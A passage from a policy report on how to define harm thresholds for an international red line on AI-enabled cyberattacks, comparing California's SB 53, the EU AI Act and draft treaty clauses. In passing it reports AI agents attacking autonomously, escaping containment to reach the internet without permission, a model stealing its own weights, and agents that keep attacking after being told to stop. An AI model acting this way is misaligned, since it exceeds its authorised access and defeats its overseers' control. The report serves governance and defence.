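The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a third approach. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

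The definition has no money threshold, and a single death meets its casualty threshold. The death of a patient after the Synnovis attack in London would have qualified if the attack had happened in the EU and an AI system had caused or contributed to it. The word "indirectly" makes it easier to include deaths from delayed treatment.

The bank attack fits the definition less clearly. Banking is critical infrastructure, but the banks restored their records after nine days, so a developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. "Irreversible" is a poor choice of word for cyberattacks, because companies usually recover from even the worst of them. As with SB 53's wording, it is also unclear whether "serious harm to property" covers lost trade. The definition might therefore exclude an attack that cost $3 billion but include a much smaller one that wrecked a single turbine.

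The Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models partly closes this gap. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It gives them two days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and a model's theft of its own weights. The bank attack would very probably be a serious breach however a court classified the $3 billion. The developer would have to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if it had not finished adding up the losses.

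The timetable also shows how to rank harms by urgency without putting a price on them. It puts a disrupted power grid before a death, presumably because officials may still be able to limit the disruption.

### Why governments prefer factors to figures

No treaty or agreed norm on cyber operations between governments seems to set a fixed threshold in money or deaths. The closest equivalent is in the United Nations convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. It defines a serious crime by the punishment (a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison) rather than by the damage.

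Governments do use figures in their domestic rules. China sorts cybersecurity incidents into four levels using both descriptions and numbers, and an incident belongs to the highest level for which it meets any one threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' legal guide *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. The EU uses an open list of factors to decide when to punish a foreign attacker, but it uses figures when it regulates companies. Under a 2024 regulation, cloud providers and certain other digital businesses must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of their yearly turnover, whichever is lower. The €500,000 figure is less than a thousandth of SB 53's $1 billion.

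One reason for the difference is the difficulty of measuring harm. The *Tallinn Manual* includes measurability among its factors, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this factor is particularly hard to apply to cyber events because the damage is difficult to quantify. A company can usually work out its direct losses within a few weeks, but a government deciding how to respond to an attack on its whole economy may have to act within days. Published estimates of the damage from NotPetya still differ years later.

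Another reason for avoiding numerical thresholds is that governments like to keep attackers guessing. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper by Hurel and Mott for the British defence institute RUSI, advises countries to balance "strategic ambiguity and credible signalling" when they set red lines for cyber operations. If a government announced that it would respond to any attack costing more than $1 billion, a hostile agency could aim for $900 million. This argument is sound for deterrence between rival governments but much weaker for AI developers, who need to know the rule to follow it.

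Any particular number is also hard to defend. According to The Future Society, the experts in London found it difficult to set a threshold that was not arbitrary for AI systems that improve other AI systems, because the improvement is continuous and has already begun. Financial losses are continuous too, and nobody can show that an attack becomes unacceptable between $999 million and $1 billion. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but they still serve drivers better than a list of seven factors would.

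*Cyber Red Flags*, a paper from the European technology policy institute interface, argues that existing ideas of responsible behaviour are too vague to guide governments. It proposes seven warning signs that a government-backed operation has become irresponsible, including injury to people, widespread psychological harm, disruption of physical systems and loss of control over the operation. Because these are kinds of event, officials can recognise most of them without estimating the total loss. Loss of control would apply, for example, if an intelligence agency's AI agents kept attacking after it had told them to stop.

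Red lines for AI need even more precision, because developers have to test their models against them before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends first marking which behaviour is definitely acceptable and which is definitely not. Regulators and experts then narrow the grey area between the two by working through cases. If this method were applied to the Beijing statement, almost everyone would agree that a $10,000 loss is not "serious" and that a $10 billion loss is. The tests that governments use now would leave most of the range between those amounts to be argued over after an attack, when it is too late to decide whether to release the model.

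## Rewriting the thresholds for an international red line

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to put the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois into an international agreement. The closest work addresses related questions. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the problems of implementing a law like SB 53 matter worldwide, and expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the norms governments have developed for cyberspace.

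*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six American state bills with the EU's code of practice and two frameworks that companies wrote or signed. It found broad agreement on what developers should do, such as publish a safety framework and assess risks, but much less on which harms should count. The American bills in force or under discussion use high casualty and money thresholds, while the EU counts more kinds of harm. Negotiators drafting an international red line would therefore find it easier to borrow California's duties for developers than its threshold.

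### What $1 billion means in four countries

A $1 billion loss matters more to a small economy than to a large one. The table compares the United States with Kenya, Malawi and Vanuatu, a Pacific island country. *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the World Bank's list from the American accreditation body ACPE, classes Kenya and Vanuatu as lower-middle-income countries and Malawi as low-income. Output here means gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year. The American figure comes from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), and the others come from the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Kenya* (2026) and its equivalents for Malawi (2026) and Vanuatu (2026).

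| Country | Output in 2025 | $1 billion as a share of output | Time the country takes to produce $1 billion | 1 percent of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30.8 trillion | 0.003 percent | 17 minutes | $308 billion |
| Kenya | $135.9 billion | 0.74 percent | 2.7 days | $1.36 billion |
| Malawi | $14.9 billion | 6.7 percent | 24 days | $149 million |
| Vanuatu | $1.35 billion | 74 percent | 270 days | $13.5 million |

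In November 2022, suspected ransomware shut down all of the Vanuatu government's systems, including those of the police, hospitals and customs, for more than 11 days, according to the Government of Vanuatu's *Cyber Security in Vanuatu*. Islands Business' *Vanuatu ransomware attack a lesson for others* reports that taxes went unpaid, medical operations did not go ahead, and whole ministries went back to keeping records on notepads. Even if the attack had also stopped every private business in the country, 11 days of lost output would have come to about $41 million at the 2025 rate, or 4 percent of SB 53's threshold.

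Drafters could replace the fixed sum with a share of national output, but no single share suits all four countries. At 1 percent, the threshold for the United States would be $308 billion, more than four times the cost of the most expensive event in Johansmeyer's catalogue of past attacks. If the share were set so that the US threshold was $1 billion, the threshold for Vanuatu would be about $44,000, which one fraudulent bank transfer could exceed.

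The dollar value of a threshold set as a share of a country's output would also change for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks. The World Bank's figure for Malawi's output fell by 15 percent in 2024 and rose by 32 percent in 2025. The bank usually converts local currency into dollars at the official exchange rate, so a devaluation can lower the figure even if the country produces as much as before. A single attack can also hit many countries, as NotPetya did when it spread through at least 65, so a treaty would have to specify whether the threshold applies to one country's loss or to the combined loss.

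Setting the threshold at $1 billion or 1 percent of a country's annual output, whichever is lower, would reduce most of these problems. The EU uses the same approach for companies in its incident-reporting rules. The threshold would stay at $1 billion for the United States and Kenya but fall to $149 million for Malawi and $13.5 million for Vanuatu. Large countries might resist a rule that attaches heavy consequences to a $13.5 million loss, but that loss would be as serious for Vanuatu as a $308 billion loss would be for the United States.

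### Counting the people affected

A threshold based on the number of people affected would not require an exchange rate or give extra weight to the property of rich countries. It would have covered the attack on Vanuatu, which the government said disrupted services to more than 315,000 people. But that is roughly the whole population, so the government seems to have counted everyone who might have needed a service, whether or not they needed one at the time.

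Multiplying the number of people affected by the days of disruption would make the count more informative. By that measure, the Vanuatu attack caused about 3.5 million person-days of disruption. A threshold of 1 million person-days would cover an attack that left 500,000 people without electricity for two days. The threshold would need a list of essential services, such as power, water, payments, hospital care and emergency calls. It would also need a minimum interruption of perhaps a day. Without that minimum, a one-hour fault on a mobile network with 30 million customers would cross the threshold, at 1.25 million person-days.

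This test is quick to apply because a power company usually knows within hours how many customers have lost power, whereas a good estimate of financial losses takes weeks. But it would miss attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped the carmaker's production lines without cutting off anyone's electricity or medical care.

An agreement between countries should probably use both the money test and the casualty test, and treat meeting either one as crossing the red line. The money test would have to refer to "economic loss" instead of SB 53's "property", because governments have no common court to decide whether lost income is property. Its threshold should also rise with inflation, since treaties can last for decades.

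### Who would certify the deaths

The casualty figure needs less rewriting than the money figure because a fixed number of people, whether 50 or 100, could apply in every country. Few governments would sign an agreement that adjusted the number for population, since a death would then count for less in a large country than in a small one.

A harder question is who decides whether the number has been reached. In California, the attorney general would make the case and a court would rule on it. Between countries, the victim's government holds the medical records, but it has a reason to report a high figure if that leads to sanctions. The attacker's or developer's government has a reason to prefer a low figure and has no access to the records. The victim's government may not even be able to count the deaths. In Vanuatu, the systems that failed included those of the hospitals and the civil registry,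 where a government would normally get its figures on deaths.

Most deaths from a cyberattack would be indirect, so someone would have to count them by comparing the death rate with the usual one. This is easier in a small country. If a country of 315,000 people has six deaths a year per 1,000 people, about 57 people die there in an ordinary 11-day period, and chance alone often moves that number by seven or eight. Another 51 deaths would nearly double it, which would be easy to notice. In the United States, where roughly 90,000 people die in 11 days, 51 more would not be noticeable in the national figures, so investigators would need records from the hospitals that the attack had disrupted.

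Governments could appoint a panel of medical statisticians before any attack. A government that wanted to claim a breach would have to give the panel anonymised hospital records. The panel would estimate the number of extra deaths, and could publish a provisional finding after 30 days and a final one after a year.

### Proving that nobody was supervising

SB 53's autonomy condition would be the hardest element to apply between countries. To show that an attack had "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a government would have to prove what people in another country did not do, and the attacker or the developer would hold most of the evidence.

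The victim of an attack may be able to tell that AI agents carried it out, but not whether a person was supervising them. According to Arnold and Llerena, Hugging Face's first statement described an autonomous AI agent that had conducted the attack from end to end, five days before OpenAI revealed whose agents they were. But Hugging Face could not have told from its own systems whether somebody elsewhere was reading the agents' output and could have stopped them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could describe the handful of human approvals because the spies were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company would have had those records.

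Governments would also have good reasons to lie about whether anyone supervised an attack. If the red line covered only unsupervised attacks, a government accused of crossing it could claim that an officer had been in charge throughout. If it were instead accused of ordering the attack, it could claim that the model had acted alone. Other countries would have little basis for deciding which claim was true.

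Even if everyone told the truth, the condition would encourage the wrong behavior. An intelligence agency could comply with the red line by assigning someone to watch its model destroy a power grid.

In recent diplomacy, governments have instead treated human control as a duty. The British government wants countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side has explained how this will work. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, suggests steps that the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

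An agreement could use that idea and avoid SB 53's problem by counting any sufficiently harmful attack, whether or not a person had supervised it. Separately, it would require any government that uses a model for hacking to keep a person able to stop it, and to keep logs that show this. In a dispute, a government that did not produce the logs would be presumed to have broken this duty. Governments may refuse to show the logs to a rival because they would reveal targets and methods. They would then lose the dispute over that duty, but their refusal would not affect whether the attack itself crossed the line.

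### If every government exempts itself

SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Under another provision, nothing in the act applies where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Both exceptions are understandable in a state law, since a state has limited power over national defence. In a treaty, they would let each government exempt its own agencies and contractors from the red line.

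The word "lawful" would do little to limit this. Spying is normally legal in the country that does it, even though it is a crime in the country it targets. If the group behind the 2025 campaign was working for the Chinese state, as Anthropic believed, China could have called its work lawful. A government could also give a criminal gang a contract and then call the gang's work lawful.

The prohibition would still cover damage by people whom no government has authorised (criminals, companies acting on their own account, and officials who exceed their powers) and by models that attack without instructions from anyone. Criminal law already deals with most of these people, so the main addition would be models acting without instructions. That addition has some value, because the Hugging Face intrusion was of this kind and governments of all sorts have reason to fear a larger one. But the prohibition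 would exclude government-authorised attackers, who include some of the most capable in the world.

A better course is to drop the exemption and rely on the severity threshold. Ordinary spying copies data and seldom kills anyone or costs $1 billion, so most of it would fall outside the rule without an exemption. Governments would give up only large-scale sabotage with AI in peacetime, and the rule could state that the laws of war govern armed conflict. The only exemption that seems necessary is for work done with the computer owner's consent, such as a company testing its own defences.

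Negotiations could easily fail on this point. A government that plans to sabotage a rival's power grid in a crisis will not want to promise not to, and it may doubt that the rival would keep the same promise. If governments cannot agree, a red line limited to runaway models and criminals would still be better than none, provided that it is not worded as if it covered more.

SB 53's other exclusions need only small changes. The rule that a fall in share prices is not damage can stay as it is, and so can the exclusion for harm involving other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information would need an agreed definition of "publicly accessible", because a page that anyone can read in London may be blocked in another country.

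### Replacing the attorney general

California's rule works, as far as it does, because the state can require companies to report incidents and its attorney general can sue those that do not. A treaty binds governments, so each government would have to pass a law requiring its own developers to report, and then share the reports.

SB 53 allows the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. A country in Australia's position would depend on the federal government to forward the report. Arnold and Llerena point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that allows exchanges with outside countries under confidentiality agreements, and they argue that the United States and its close allies should share selected information. An arrangement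 among allies would be easier to set up, but it would exclude China, which would leave a very large gap in a red line on frontier models.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Legislators could extend this to an international rule, so that a company would file only one report. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. If governments published an agreed threshold as a standard, these developers would have to address it in their frameworks without a new state law, although they could adopt as little of it as they liked.

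The government of the developer's home country would hold most of the power to impose consequences, since it can order the company to withdraw a model. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A government could use similar powers to suspend a model after a serious breach. Other countries could close their markets to the company, as the scientists in Beijing proposed, or freeze the assets of those responsible, as the EU already can.

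ARI criticised SB 53 for having no emergency response, arguing that transparency and verification may be too slow to protect the public from an unexpected danger. An international red line would also have this weakness, because dozens of governments would be slower than California. The home government would therefore need to suspend a dangerous model provisionally, before any international panel finished its work.

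That leaves home governments to judge their own companies, and sometimes their own spies. California has a milder version of this problem because it depends on the AI industry for jobs and taxes, but its attorney general can investigate OpenAI without accusing the state of an attack. There is no international equivalent of the attorney general. An independent panel could publish findings that embarrass a government, but it could not make the United States or China suspend a model.

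### Objections to a harm threshold between countries

One objection is that harm is known only after someone has crossed the line. If a red line forbids attacks that kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, no one can be certain that an attack has crossed it until there are at least 51 victims. A limit on what models may do or be able to do ought to prevent the attack.

The usual answer is to forbid the risk of such harm as well as the harm itself, which is how SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. The difficulty is then in testing for that risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposed American framework, pointed out that there are still no agreed methods for evaluating cyber capability or loss of control. The framework would have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop these methods later, together with the companies whose models would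 be tested. Other governments, especially China's, would be unlikely to accept tests developed this way.

The word "material" would also cause trouble, because SB 53 does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. One government might ban a model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 billion attack, while another might not act below 20 percent. Until there are common tests, a rule about risk will work best on the clearest cases, such as a model that has already attacked real companies without instructions, or one that can break into well-defended networks alone in repeated trials. Minor incidents supply some of the missing evidence, which is a reason to require governments to report them.

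Disputes over losses are a second difficulty. Estimates come late, and the parties have money and reputations at stake. These disputes matter less for the largest attacks. Published estimates of NotPetya's losses differ widely, but all exceed $1 billion, so the attack would have crossed the threshold on any of them. For attacks near the threshold, where disputes could change the result, counting the people left without essential services is faster and harder to dispute. A panel could also place an attack in a wide band of losses, as the Cyber Monitoring Centre does, and leave the exact sum to insurers.

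Diplomats may worry more that a $1 billion threshold will seem to permit any attack below it. A hostile agency that caused $900 million of damage could claim to have respected the agreement. Drafters could add a sentence making clear that the agreement authorises nothing and that all other obligations remain. SB 53 has a similar clause, which makes its duties cumulative with those under any other law. Such a clause is legally enough, but a treaty can still change expectations. Some governments might find it harder to gather support for a response to a $900 million attack once everyone had agreed on a higher number. Attaching some duty to much smaller attacks would reduce this effect, because a $900 million attack would then breach or trigger part of the agreement.

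Finally, attackers can split an operation across a dozen countries, so each government sees only a small part of the loss. An agreement would therefore need an aggregation rule instead of SB 53's "single incident" requirement. The rule could add together the losses from attacks that share an operator, an instruction or an exploited flaw, over perhaps a year.

The rule would work only if one office collected reports of all the attacks. Developers would also have to help, because a company that runs its model on its own servers may notice that one account is behind several intrusions. Attackers who used a different downloaded model for each country would be much harder to connect. No wording can fix that, but police face the same problem with organised crime, and few people think that is a reason to stop linking related thefts.

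### Three illustrative clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, not proposals that any government or organisation has made. "Severe harm" in the second and third means any of these results from one attack or from linked attacks within a year:

- death of or serious injury to more than 50 people
- 1 million person-days without an essential service
- economic loss of more than $1 billion, or more than 1 percent of a country's yearly output if that is lower

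A red line carried over from SB 53 could read, "Each party shall prevent frontier models from carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision, a cyberattack that in a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The lawful activity of a party's government is exempt."

> *Deployment ban.* No party shall use an AI system, or allow anyone in its territory to use or release one, if there is a foreseeable and material risk that the system will carry out or materially assist cyberattacks that cause severe harm.

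> *Tiered rule.* A party shall notify a common office and every affected party within 72 hours of learning that an AI system has broken into or disrupted another organisation's computers. If an expert panel finds that the attacks caused severe harm, the parties shall suspend the system and may close their markets to those responsible.

SB 53 requires companies to describe and report attacks but doesn't forbid them, so a red line that borrows its clause needs a verb that prohibits them. The table tests the clauses on three real events. NotPetya spread in 2017, before frontier models existed, so the test supposes that government hackers directed one to write and release it. The United States blamed the real attack on Russia's military.

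| Event | SB 53 carried over | Deployment ban | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, with the supposed model | Not covered, because people directed the model; the government exemption might also apply | Probably covered, because malware that spreads by itself poses an obvious risk of severe harm | Notification and consequences |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Not covered, because people approved the main steps and the known harm was small | Open to argument | Notification only |
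| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Not covered, because the harm was small | Open to argument | Notification only |

The carried-over clause covers none of the three cases. Without the autonomy condition and the government exemption, it would probably cover NotPetya, but the other two would still fall far below both the money and casualty thresholds. California can accept some of these gaps because its ordinary criminal law applies to the hackers, but a treaty meant to restrain foreign governments would have no such law to fall back on.

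The result under the deployment ban depends on what people could have foreseen. In the Hugging Face case, a critic could say a very costly attack was foreseeable once OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI could answer that it had meant to keep the models isolated and that even the escape did little damage. The ban's wording also matters, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a ban that copied this definition would not have applied to a test inside the company.

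The espionage campaign raises the opposite worry, that the ban might cover too much. The spies misused a general programming tool. If a foreseeable chance of helping hackers were enough, governments would have to withdraw most of the best coding models. To avoid this, a court or panel would have to interpret "material" strictly enough, with no guidance from the clause.

The tiered rule covers every case in some way and reserves its consequences for the one that did enormous damage. The Vanuatu attack would also have reached the consequences tier if an AI system had carried it out, because 3.5 million person-days is well above the limit. However, this test favors the rule, since anyone drafting it now already knows about these events. The first tier could also produce a flood of notices, as criminals increasingly use AI for ordinary break-ins. Governments could report minor break-ins in periodic,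 combined reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for companies.

The tiered rule's greater weakness is that governments will not report their own spying. In the 2025 campaign, the notice would have come from the United States, because an American company detected the misuse of its model. If a spy agency used a model from its own country, its government would keep quiet, and the victims might never learn that AI was involved. The rule would work better for accidents, where the developer's government has less to hide. After the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, for example, the United States would have had to tell Australia within 72 hours of hearing about it from OpenAI. The United States would still need a domestic law broader than SB 53 to make OpenAI report the breach.
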